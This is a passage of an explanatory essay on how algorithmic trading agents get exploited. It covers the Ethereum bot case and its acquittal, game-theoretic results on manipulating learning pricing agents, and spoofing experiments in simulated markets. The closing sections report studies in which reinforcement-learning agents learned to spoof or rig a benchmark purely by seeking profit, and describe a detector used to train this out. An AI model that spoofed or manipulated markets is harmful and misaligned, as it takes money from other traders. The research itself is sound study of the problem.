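4. The bots bought and pushed up the prices, and the brothers sold to them at the top. The bots were left with tokens that were almost worthless.

The pool in the previous section, which held 1,000 tokens and 100,000 dollars, shows why the losses were so large. Suppose a bot expects a very large purchase and spends 100,000 dollars ahead of it, which buys 500 tokens. The brothers, who already own 500 tokens, sell them to the pool for 100,000 dollars, twice what they were worth at the starting price. When the bot then sells its own 500 tokens, it gets back only about 33,000 dollars. The bot would have made money if the expected purchase had gone through, but it had no protection against somebody removing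 it.

Prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024. Protos' *Code is Law* lists the charges as wire fraud and conspiracies to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property, though other outlets omit the stolen property charge. The trial began in October 2025. The prosecution argued that signing an invalid block was a lie told to get other people's money, while the defence called the scheme a legitimate trading strategy in a risky, unregulated market. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November, after the jury failed to agree in three days of deliberation. One juror later said the panel had struggled to find the right legal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*.

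Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reported that prosecutors had asked for a second trial to be held as early as February 2026. Instead, Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, which is a false statement that could affect what someone does. Clarke ruled that the evidence did not show one, even when read in the way most favourable to the prosecution.

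Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains her reasoning. Placing a purchase in the waiting area did not promise the bots that it would execute alongside their trades, and the bait purchases did execute less than a minute later. The prosecution had also not shown that a validator's signature is a promise to publish a valid block. The signature might instead commit the validator either to propose the block or to pay a penalty, and the brothers' validator paid a penalty of about one ether. The relay had never checked the two zeroed fields, so the false entries could not have influenced it.

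The last of these points seems the least comfortable to me, because it means fraud law protects a careless recipient less than a careful one. If the relay had checked the fields, though, it would have kept the contents hidden and the scheme would have failed.

Clarke distinguished the case from spoofing, which can amount to misrepresentation on regulated exchanges because their rules prohibit it. She found that Ethereum had no comparable terms of use. She also relied on an earlier ruling that set aside the wire-fraud conviction of Avraham Eisenberg, who took more than $100 million from the Mango Markets exchange. An operator that wants legal protection for its trading agents may therefore do better on a platform with binding rules than on one whose only rules are in its software.

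The ruling left the loss with the bots' owners. According to FindLaw, the prosecution had alleged three victims, two of whom never came forward. Clarke treated the bots' predictability as their owners' risk under wire fraud law. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she expressly left open whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke a law they had not been charged under.

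According to BTC-ECHO, relays have since tightened their checks, which closes the particular gap the brothers used. Some services also send orders directly to the firms that assemble blocks, which hides the orders from bots but requires users to trust a few companies.

### What changes when the program learns

The Singapore courts came closest to addressing programs that learn. The Court of Appeal considered it significant that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to changing conditions. The trial court expected the law on computers' knowledge to develop as disputes involving AI arose. Kingsley Napley, a law firm, points out that the case might have been much harder if the program had chosen its own price limits. It also quotes Lord Briggs, a British judge, who was confident in 2018 that courts would eventually cope with machines because they were already accustomed to identifying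 the governing mind of a company.

Suppose a learned agent discovers through trial and error that one exchange's forced purchases will pay any price, and starts posting offers at 250 times the going rate. Nobody chose that price, so asking what the programmer knew when he wrote the program would reveal very little. The Court of Appeal's longer period helps here, because the agent's principal may notice the strange profits and let the agent carry on. But a principal who never looks at the trades is harder to catch, unless a court decides that it ought to have looked. Lord Mance's test would be easier to apply, since a price can be obviously mistaken however the seller's program arrived at it. (Whether a learned exploiter can itself have unlawful intent is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

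## A seller that learns its price and a buyer that waits

Timber Hill's program responded to a trade the same way every time, so the Oslo traders only had to work out its rule. An agent that learns from its trades can be exploited in another way, because counterparties can choose what it learns. Computer scientists have developed much of the mathematics of this problem, mostly for online advertising, where one program may sell to the same buyer thousands of times a day.

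### The price of one refusal

Suppose an agent offers a buyer one unit of the same good in each of 100 rounds. Each unit is worth 0.80 to the buyer, but the agent knows only that the value lies between 0 and 1. It sets the price at the midpoint of the values still possible, then keeps the upper half if the buyer accepts and the lower half if the buyer refuses. After ten offers the range is narrower than 0.001, and the agent posts the lowest price in that range for the other 90 rounds.

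| Round | Truthful buyer | Buyer that refuses once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, accepts | 0.500, refuses |
| 2 | 0.750, accepts | 0.250, accepts |
| 3 | 0.875, refuses | 0.375, accepts |
| 4 | 0.813, refuses | 0.438, accepts |
| 5 | 0.781, accepts | 0.469, accepts |
| 11 to 100 | 0.800, accepts | 0.499, accepts |
| Buyer keeps in total | 0.39 | 30.3 |
| Seller earns in total | 76.4 | 48.9 |

The truthful buyer accepts any price below its value of 0.80, so the price soon settles just under that value and the buyer gains almost nothing. The other buyer refuses the first offer, giving up a gain of 0.30, and then pays about 0.30 less than the truthful buyer in nearly every later round. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, point out that a single lie is enough to manipulate a seller who searches this way.

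A patient buyer can do even better, and its best plan is to refuse the first six offers. Every price after that is below 0.016. The buyer then keeps 73.8, and the seller earns about 1.4 over all 100 rounds.

### Regret and strategic regret

Designers of learning algorithms usually judge them by regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned over the same rounds:

$$\mathrm{Reg} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_{i,t} - r_{i_t,t}\right)$$

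Here $i_t$ is the action the algorithm took in round t, and $r_{i,t}$ is what action i would have earned in that round. An algorithm is "no-regret" if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

A seller can have low regret and still be exploited, as the halving seller was. The buyer that refused 0.50 behaved exactly like one whose value was just under 0.50. Given those answers, the best fixed price would have earned just under 50. The seller earned 48.9, so its regret was only about 1.

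Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, therefore proposed a tougher measure, strategic regret. It assumes that the buyer has studied the seller's algorithm and answers in whatever way benefits it most. It then compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. When the buyer's value is always v, this is

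$$\mathrm{SReg} = Tv - \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the price in round t, and $a_t$ is 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 if it refuses. Against a fully patient buyer, the halving seller has a strategic regret of 78.6 out of a possible 80.

### Why the seller needs an impatient buyer

A buyer that refuses a good price now to get better prices later gains less by doing so if it cares less about later rounds. Amin and colleagues represent this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A gain in round t counts for $\gamma^{t-1}$ times its face value, and the sum of these weights is the buyer's horizon, $T_\gamma$. With γ = 0.9, equal gains in 100 rounds are worth about as much to the buyer as 10 rounds without discounting.

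Amin and colleagues proved that for any pricing algorithm, there is some buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least $T_\gamma/12$. If the buyer doesn't discount, this is T/12, so the average loss per round never disappears. The proof treats the whole relationship as one large sale. A patient buyer can pick the sequence of answers that suits it best, including the sequence that a buyer with a lower value would give. The seller is then no better off than someone making a single sale to a buyer whose value they don't know, and such a seller always has to leave some buyers a gain.

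When the buyer does discount, the seller can protect itself by lowering its price slowly. Amin and colleagues' Monotone algorithm starts at 1, cuts the price by a fixed fraction after each refusal and otherwise keeps it the same. Their recommended cut for 100 rounds is about 9 per cent. In the example, a buyer with γ = 0.9 would refuse three offers from the halving seller, which would earn 11.9. Against Monotone, the same buyer refuses nine offers before accepting a price of 0.42, and the seller earns 38.6, which is still less than half of 80.

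For a buyer whose value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues suggest testing and using prices in separate stages. The seller tries each price on a list for a set number of rounds, posts the best earner for a while, and then starts again with a longer cycle. The buyer has no reason to lie in the second stage, because its answers then don't affect later prices. The buyer loses more by lying when tests are longer, but longer tests leave the seller fewer rounds to use what it has learned.

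It is reasonable to assume that buyers are impatient in advertising, where the chance to reach someone who has just looked at a product soon loses its value. The assumption is less safe when the buyer is an agent restocking a warehouse, which can often wait, or when the seller needs cash before the end of the quarter. Drutsa (2018) found in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* that if the two sides are equally patient, a seller that knows how buyers' values are distributed can do no better than post one constant price. A "big deal", in which the buyer pays for every round in advance or gets nothing, does equally well. If the seller is less patient than the buyer, the big deal earns more than the constant price.

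### Punishing refusals

Mohri and Muñoz Medina combined fast search with a penalty. When the buyer refuses a price, the seller repeats it for several rounds before offering anything lower. A buyer that lies goes without the good for all of those rounds, so a long enough penalty makes lying pointless for an impatient buyer. But when the refusal is honest, the seller loses sales by repeating a price that is too high.

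*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) analyses an algorithm called PRRFES, which also repeats refused prices but doesn't treat a refusal as final. It may later return to the refused price and even go above it, so a buyer that pretends to have a low value can't rely on keeping the low price. Its strategic regret grows in proportion to log log T. For a million rounds, log log T is about 2.6, while the square root of T, which governs the guarantee for Monotone, is 1,000. Both figures leave out constant factors. No algorithm's regret can grow more slowly than this, even against truthful buyers, so strategic buyers don't worsen the best growth rate a seller can achieve.

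Buyers may be confused when a price they have refused comes back. Drutsa also designed an algorithm that never lowers its price and achieves the same log log T rate. Refusing an offer can then delay or prevent an increase, but it can't bring the price down. These algorithms still need an impatient buyer. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), summarising these results, notes that every algorithm's strategic regret grows in proportion to T when γ = 1.

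### When the buyer is the one that learns

A seller can exploit a learning buyer too. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies buyers that use "mean-based" algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose past results are clearly worse than another's. Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be the total that action i would have earned up to round t, and let T be the number of rounds. An algorithm is δ-mean-based if, whenever $\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \delta T$ for some other action j, it chooses i with probability at most δ. It is mean-based if δ can shrink to zero as T grows. Several standard no-regret algorithms have this property, including multiplicative weights, which keeps a weight for each action and raises the weights of those that have done well.

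Their example works as follows with 600 rounds. In each round the good is worth 0.25 to the buyer with probability one half, and 0.50 or 1 with probability one quarter each. The best fixed price earns the seller 150 on average. The exploiting seller instead gives the good away for the first 300 rounds and charges 1 for the rest. The buyer's algorithm keeps a separate record for each of the three values:

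- At a value of 1, the buyer never loses by buying, so it buys throughout.
- At 0.50, buying gains 0.50 a round in the first half and loses 0.50 a round in the second. The total only returns to zero in round 600, so the buyer keeps buying at twice what the good is worth to it.
- At 0.25, buying gains 0.25 a round and later loses 0.75 a round. The total reaches zero at round 400, and the buyer stops.

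The seller earns 100 between rounds 301 and 400, when the buyer always buys, and another 100 over the last 200 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time, for a total of 200 instead of 150. By offering more options and choosing when to make them free or expensive, the seller can take nearly all of the buyer's value of 300. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several buyers at once, with a seller that needs to know only that the buyers are mean-based.

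The simplest defence is for the buyer never to bid more than the good is worth. This reduces the damage but doesn't end it. In the same example, a seller facing such a buyer can still earn 175 by withholding the cheap option for the first 200 rounds.

Braverman and colleagues also found a learning algorithm for the buyer that removes all of the seller's extra profit. It compares the buyer's results at each value with what the buyer would have earned by behaving as it does at lower values. A buyer with a value of 0.50 would notice that it could do better by behaving as it does at 0.25, where it gave up at round 400. Against a buyer using this algorithm, the seller can do no better in the long run than post the best fixed price.

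### Swap regret and the Stackelberg value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked the same question about repeated games in general. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most that one player can earn by committing to a strategy in public and letting the other player choose its best reply. If the exploiter commits to a mix of actions α, and b is a best reply for the learner, the value is

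$$V = \max_{\alpha}\ \max_{b \in BR(\alpha)} u_O(\alpha, b)$$

where $u_O$ is the exploiter's payoff and BR(α) is the set of best replies. Under mild conditions, an exploiter can earn almost V per round against any no-regret learner, simply by sticking to the right mix until the learner adapts. Against a mean-based learner it can sometimes earn much more. The table shows a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the exploiter's payoff first and the learner's second.

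| | Learner plays Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploiter plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Exploiter plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. If the exploiter commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the exploiter loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the exploiter more than zero on average.

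Suppose the exploiter plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far. During the first half, Left's total rises to 50, Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at zero, so the learner plays Left. After the exploiter switches, Left loses its lead in about 50 rounds. The learner then plays Right for the remaining 450 or so, because Middle's total takes until the end to get back to zero. The exploiter earns 2 in each of those rounds, or about 900 in total.

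The learner ends with nothing, and yet it has no regret, since no single action would have earned more than zero over the 1,000 rounds. Its mistake shows up only in the rounds in which it played Right. If it had played Middle in those rounds, it would have earned about 450. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It asks how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with some other action of its choice:

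$$\mathrm{Reg}_{swap} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_{\pi(i_t),t} - r_{i_t,t}\right)$$

where π is a rule that assigns a replacement to every action.

A learner whose swap regret grows more slowly than T limits the exploiter to about V per round. If the learner has low swap regret, each action b it plays must be close to a best reply to the mix of actions the exploiter played in the rounds when the learner chose b. Otherwise, the learner could have gained by replacing b in those rounds. V is the most the exploiter can earn from any mix when the learner gives a best reply, so the exploiter averages at most about V across the rounds for each b, and therefore overall. In the example, a learner with low swap regret could not have kept playing Right against an exploiter that always played Bottom.

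According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), an exploiter's best long-run plan against a learner with low swap regret is to repeat its Stackelberg strategy every round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that if an algorithm lacks low swap regret, an exploiter can beat the Stackelberg value in some game by a constant amount per round. With only two actions, low regret and low swap regret are equivalent, but this protects a learner only when its payoffs stay fixed. Braverman and colleagues' buyer chose between two bids and still lost, because its value for the item kept changing.

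The cap is also of little use to a learner whose opponent has a very high Stackelberg value, as the halving seller's does. If the buyer commits to refusing any price above 0.01, the seller's best response is to charge 0.01, so the buyer's Stackelberg value is about 0.79 per round out of 0.80. A seller with no swap regret would learn to accept this. Low swap regret keeps a learner from doing worse than it would by best-responding to a commitment, but a seller may need to resist the commitment itself.

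### Two learners facing each other

When both sides use learning agents, a principal can exploit the other side by giving its own agent false information. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studied second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person bidding directly in such an auction has no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them.

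Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two multiplicative-weights agents whose principals valued the item at 1 and 0.50. The higher-value agent won almost every auction, as expected, but it paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.50. The losing agent earned nothing whether it bid 0.10 or 0.50, so it had no reason to settle on 0.50. Its bids stayed scattered below 0.50.

A principal can therefore gain by lying to its own agent. Against a rival with a value of 0.50, a principal who values the item at 0.40 would lose nearly every auction if it were honest with its agent. If it tells the agent that the item is worth 1, the agent wins almost every time and pays about 0.27. The rival's agent still meets its own standard of low regret.

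Kolumbus and Nisan found that principals gain nothing by misleading their own agents in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Their proof covers mean-based agents and assumes that bidding settles into a stable pattern. The choice of auction can therefore remove this kind of manipulation, but the result doesn't hold for every first-price format. In a version with two advertising slots, the auctioneer's share of the total value fell from 31 per cent with honest reports to 11 per cent when principals misreported strategically, and the principals kept the rest.

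Misreporting can also backfire when both sides do it. Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), considers two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. If both firms report their costs truthfully, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that production costs 3/8 per unit when the true cost is 1/2, the agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But the rival has the same incentive to lie, and once both firms have settled on their best lies, each earns only 1/50.

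Even when both agents have low swap regret, one may still have an incentive to stop learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of definite actions that neither side wants to change alone), at least one side could earn substantially more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead.

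To find that strategy, the exploiter has to know the learner's payoffs or discover them by experiment. Brown and colleagues constructed games in which this takes a manageable number of rounds against a learner with low swap regret, but against a mean-based learner the number grows exponentially with the size of the game. So a mean-based learner can be harder to study despite its weaker guarantee, probably because its long record of past results makes it slow to react to anything new.

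### How hard it is to find the best exploit

Even an exploiter that knows everything may be unable to compute its best plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal strategy against multiplicative weights unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to mean-based learners generally, provided that δ shrinks fast enough as T grows. The problem remains hard even if the exploiter can randomize its actions in every round.

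This is poor protection in practice, because the theorems show only that the best exploit is hard to find in some games. A profitable exploit may still be easy to find, as it was for the buyer that refused one offer and for the seller that gave its goods away for 300 rounds.

Games in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss are much easier to analyse. In such a game, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show, an exploiter gets close to the best possible total by making its best reply to the learner's current mix in each round. But there is also much less to gain. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) uses the following bounds for an exploiter's total reward, where $V^*$ is what it could secure against any opponent:

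$$T V^* \le \mathrm{Reward} \le T V^* + \mathrm{Regret}$$

The extra profit per round that can be made against a no-regret learner shrinks to zero. This result rarely applies to trade, because a refused offer can leave both sides worse off.

### Where real markets differ

In most of these models, the exploiter knows a lot. Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its algorithm, and Mohri and Muñoz Medina say that this matches practice on advertising exchanges, but Braverman and colleagues note that search engines generally don't publish the formulas behind their minimum prices. Secrecy gives only limited protection, because some exploits work against a whole class of algorithms. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that bidding on Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning, although that does not show that the bidders are mean-based. A language-model agent may fit none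 of these definitions, in which case the theorems don't show whether or how it can be exploited.

The guarantees also describe what happens over a very long run. In the example with 100 rounds and γ = 0.9, Monotone's loss is only guaranteed to stay below about 324, though the seller could never have earned more than 80. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the cap from low swap regret can be just as slow to take effect, and that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions.

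A buyer's real value can also change. Drutsa's algorithms assume that it never does, and Amin and colleagues' test-and-use method assumes that it always comes from the same distribution. If the value falls because a competitor has cut its prices, the seller mistakes an honest refusal for a lie and punishes a customer it should be trying to keep.

The models also involve one buyer over many rounds. Amin and colleagues point out that no buyer gains by refusing a good offer if a different buyer arrives each time and the price depends only on earlier buyers' answers. A seller with many customers can use this by setting each customer's price from the others' behaviour, if it can tell them apart.

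Finally, the learner in these models always sees its true payoffs, but an exploiter may be able to falsify what a learner sees. Spoofers do this to simulated traders that learn from order books.

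## False orders in simulated stock markets

Spoofers post orders they intend to cancel in order to mislead traders who read the order book. The damage is hard to measure on a real exchange because nobody can rerun the same day without the false orders. Cancelling is also normal. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a study which found that traders cancel 95 per cent of limit orders on Nasdaq and that the median order lasts less than a second.

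Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan therefore built a simulated market where they could run the same session with and without a spoofer. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) introduced the model, and the 2021 paper of the same name added tests of several defences.

### How a false order raises the price

The simulated market has one stock, whose underlying value fluctuates around 100,000. Each session lasts 10,000 steps and has 28 or 65 ordinary traders, who each arrive about once every 200 steps. On each arrival, a trader gets a noisy estimate of the stock's value, withdraws its old order and posts a new one to buy or sell one share. Some traders want the stock more than others, so trading can benefit both sides. The researchers measure welfare by the traders' combined gain, or surplus.

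Some traders follow "zero intelligence" strategies, which ignore the order book. They start from their own estimate of the value and ask for a random amount of profit, so false orders can't mislead them directly. The others use heuristic belief learning, which estimates from recent orders how likely a new order is to trade. For a buyer, the estimated chance at price P is

$$f(P) = \frac{A(P)}{A(P) + R(P)}$$

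where A(P) counts the accepted bids and all the offers to sell at P or less, and R(P) counts the rejected bids at P or more. A buyer who values the unit at v picks the price that maximizes (v − P)·f(P).

Suppose v is 110 and the buyer is choosing between bids of 100 and 103. At 100, A is 4 and R is 2, so the chance is 0.67 and the expected gain is 6.7. At 103, A is 6 and R is 1, so the chance is 0.86 and the expected gain is 6.0. The buyer bids 100. Now suppose a spoofer has posted a bid for 200 units at 100, one tick below the best bid, and nobody has accepted it. If the buyer counts each unit as a rejected bid, R at 100 rises to 202 and the estimated chance falls to 0.02, so the buyer bids 103 instead. The spoofer can then move its false bid up to 102 and repeat the process.

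The Michigan spoofer does this from step 1,000 onwards, always with 200 units. Each side of the book otherwise holds about 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. The spoofer runs no risk, because ordinary traders sell one unit at a time to the best bid, and the model lets the spoofer move its order instantly when that bid disappears. A real spoofer may have to buy units it doesn't want. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) includes this risk, and its spoofer stays out of the market when the expected loss from such a purchase is too large.

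The researchers first kept every trader's strategy fixed and compared sessions that were identical except for the spoofing. Spoofing raised prices in all the market conditions they tried, and by more in the smaller market. Where most traders were learners, the rise tended to grow during the session, because the learners' higher bids reinforced each other's mistake. In the smaller market, learners together lost 184 on average and the other traders gained 19, a net loss of about 1 per cent of the surplus.

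The spoofer gained very little. In a separate test in the smaller market, it bought one unit, posted false orders for a while and then sold it. It made 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 when it waited without spoofing. A spoofer with more units to sell would presumably have gained more from the same false orders.

### Letting the traders choose again

Fixed strategies may exaggerate the harm, since a trader who keeps losing money by reading the order book could stop reading it. The researchers therefore used empirical game-theoretic analysis, which searches for a stable mix of strategies by simulation:

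1. They listed 11 strategies, seven that ignore the book and four that learn from it.
2. They simulated a given mix of strategies thousands of times and recorded the average payoff to each strategy.
3. They looked for a mix in which no trader would gain by switching to another strategy under consideration.
4. They tested that mix against the remaining strategies on the list. If one of them did better, they added it and searched again.

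With 28 traders and 11 strategies, there are about 473 million combinations, too many to simulate. The researchers approximated the market with a four-player game, which has only 1,001 combinations. To estimate what one trader would gain by switching strategies, they let each of the other three players stand for nine traders.

A stable mix found this way is an approximate Nash equilibrium only among the listed strategies, so a trader could still gain by switching to one that wasn't listed. The search can also miss equilibria, and many markets have more than one.

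The researchers ran the whole search once without the spoofer and once with it. The table shows the results for 65 traders whose private estimates were moderately accurate. A range means the search found more than one equilibrium.

| Changes in the share's value | Learners, no spoofing | Learners, spoofing | Surplus, no spoofing | Surplus, spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 79–83% | 80% | 43,086–43,249 | 42,961 |
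| Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Large | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |

In the first two markets, most learners keep reading the order book even though some of the orders in it may be false, because it still gives them more information than they would have without it. Spoofing therefore keeps working. The surplus falls by less than 1 per cent.

In the most volatile market, even genuine old orders are a poor guide to the next price. Spoofing removes the remaining advantage of learning from them, so the learners disappear and the surplus falls by about 5 per cent. The larger harm therefore seems to come from traders no longer using the order book, rather than from the false prices themselves. The size of that harm is uncertain, because in an equally volatile market with more accurate private estimates, the search found two equilibria under spoofing, one with 29 per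 cent learners and one with none.

### Hiding the best prices

Charging traders for cancelling orders would make spoofing more expensive, but it would also charge market makers, who cancel stale offers to avoid being sniped. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) proposes hiding part of the order book instead. The exchange hides the best K price levels on each side but still matches orders against them and reports every trade. If the bids are at 100, 97 and 95, and K is 1, traders see only 97 and 95.

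A false order works only if learners see it, so the spoofer has to place it deeper in the book, bidding 96 instead of 99 in this example. False bids further from the best price raise learners' bids less. The spoofer also can't see how many genuine orders stand between its order and a trade.

Hiding levels also deprives learners of information. In a calm market where private estimates were poor, hiding one level reduced the surplus by about 0.7 or 0.8 per cent when nobody was spoofing. In a volatile market, hiding four levels eliminated the learners and reduced the surplus by about 5 per cent.

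The researchers tested whether cloaking is worth this cost by letting 64 ordinary traders choose their strategies again while an exploiter chose whether to spoof. The exploiter bought below the share's long-run average value and sold above it, so it could make money whether or not it spoofed. The surplus figures below are for the ordinary traders.

| Market | Levels hidden | Probability of spoofing | Learners | Surplus |
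|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 100% | 95% | 41,790 |
| Calm | 1 | 0% | 98% | 41,950 |
| Medium | 0 | 100% | 65–66% | 41,750–41,780 |
| Medium | 1 | 0% or 71% | 60–72% | 41,890–42,030 |
| Volatile | 0 | 100% | 69% | 41,710 |
| Volatile | 1 | 0% or 100% | 66% or 48% | 41,590 or 41,190 |

In the calm market, hiding one level ended the spoofing and recovered about a third of the ordinary traders' losses from it. In the volatile market, the ordinary traders did worse with cloaking, even in the equilibrium where the spoofing stopped. An exchange would therefore need to know how volatile trading will be before deciding how much to hide, and volatility can change within a day.

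The spoofer can also try to uncover the hidden prices. With bids at 100 and 97 and one level hidden, it posts a small bid at 101. The exchange now hides 101 and displays 100. The spoofer places its large false bid at 99 and withdraws the small one. The false bid is now the second best, so it stays visible, and it is much closer to the best price than a bid at 96 would be. The spoofer risks somebody accepting the small bid before it is withdrawn.

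In each of the cloaked markets where the researchers tested it, a probing spoofer could earn more than the exploiter had earned in equilibrium, provided it could make enough attempts in each time step. In the calm market with one level hidden, it needed 16 attempts if it started with steps of one tick and nine if it started with steps of two. In one equilibrium of the medium market, a single attempt with a step of eight ticks was enough. The researchers concluded that the effort and risk of this probing exceed the gains, but given these results, the case for cloaking depends partly on an exchange noticing or slowing down a trader who posts and cancels so often. The spoofer's profit was also very sensitive to its settings, which the researchers chose by hand, and a learned exploiter might find good ones more reliably.

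### Ignoring part of the book

A trader can get some of the benefit of cloaking without the exchange's help. The 2021 paper tested learners that ignore one price level on each side of the book. Without spoofing, they lost little by ignoring the second level, because most of the useful information was in the best bid and best offer. The false orders usually sat at the second level, so ignoring it removed nearly all of their effect on prices. In the calm market with spoofing, learners that ignored the second level had a surplus of about 42,120, compared with at most about 41,690 for ordinary learners. The higher figure is almost the same as what ordinary learners had without spoofing.

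The spoofer could respond by moving its orders deeper. Against ordinary learners, this reduced both its profit and its effect on prices, so the defence leaves it with a worse option. But the researchers say they explored only a limited set of spoofing strategies, and their spoofer placed orders at one price level at a time. Real spoofers often place orders at several levels within milliseconds, according to *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), which develops a detector for this pattern. A trader that ignored all of those levels would discard much more of the order book's information.

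### Programs that discover spoofing

The Michigan spoofer follows rules that its designers wrote. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) asked whether a program that only seeks profit would learn to spoof on its own. His simulated market contained 1,000 traders that ignored the order book and 10 fast ones that used it to predict prices.

Byrd's agent used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. The agent could buy at once, post a bid slightly below the market, sell its holding, cancel its orders, replace an old bid with a new one, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange, with no term for spoofing.

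The agent learned to buy shares, post bids that made demand look stronger, and sell once the fast traders had pushed up the price. With its best order size, it earned about $121,000 a day, more than the $89,000 earned by a spoofer Byrd programmed by hand. A version that could not post such bids or cancel orders made $405.

The agent in this experiment learned to spoof purely by seeking profit, but Byrd had chosen its six actions and first checked that a handwritten policy could make money by spoofing with them. The agent was also extremely simple. It described the market with seven yes-or-no conditions, which allow at most 128 situations, so a program needs very little sophistication to discover spoofing when the opportunity is there.

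In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model whose results apply to any generic learning algorithm. In their model, manipulation occurs only when the algorithm takes individually innocent actions in a particular order. They found that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to algorithms learning to manipulate the market this way.

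Trading agents can also learn to manipulate a market without placing false orders. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studies a trader with holdings outside the market whose value depends on a benchmark calculated from market trades. Suppose those holdings gain 1,000 for each point the benchmark rises. If the trader raises the benchmark by 0.1 by overpaying for shares, the holdings gain 100, so the trader profits if it overpays by less than 100 in total.

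Shearer and Rauterberg tested both simple strategies and strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. The manipulator lost money in the market but gained much more from the benchmark, at the expense of anyone holding the opposite position. Its profit included its outside holdings, which gave it a built-in motive to manipulate. All the other traders used zero-intelligence strategies, which ignore the order book. Ignoring the order book protects traders against spoofing, but it did not protect against this kind of manipulation.

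Reinforcement learning is not always the best way to find a manipulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulated a market in which a trade's lasting effect on the price is not proportional to its size, a weakness similar to that of Timber Hill's program. It compared a reinforcement-learning agent with a conventional method, using the same amount of data for each. The conventional method already had the right formula for price movements and only had to estimate its parameters. It did better than the agent when prices were calm, but neither found the manipulation when prices were volatile. The comparison favours the conventional method, since a real exploiter may not know the right formula.

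### Detectors and how to evade them

Byrd also tried to train the tendency to spoof out of his agent. He recorded about 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions from simulated traders, 3 per cent of them from his handwritten spoofer, and trained a neural network to tell the spoofer's sequences from the rest. On sequences it had not seen, the network missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

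The network gives each sequence a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means certain spoofing. In one version of the agent, Byrd multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the score. In the other, a high score for a possible next action made the agent less likely to choose it.

| Agent | Average score | Agent's daily profit ($) | Order-book traders' daily result ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
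| Unrestricted | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Reward reduced by score | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Choice of action guided by score | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

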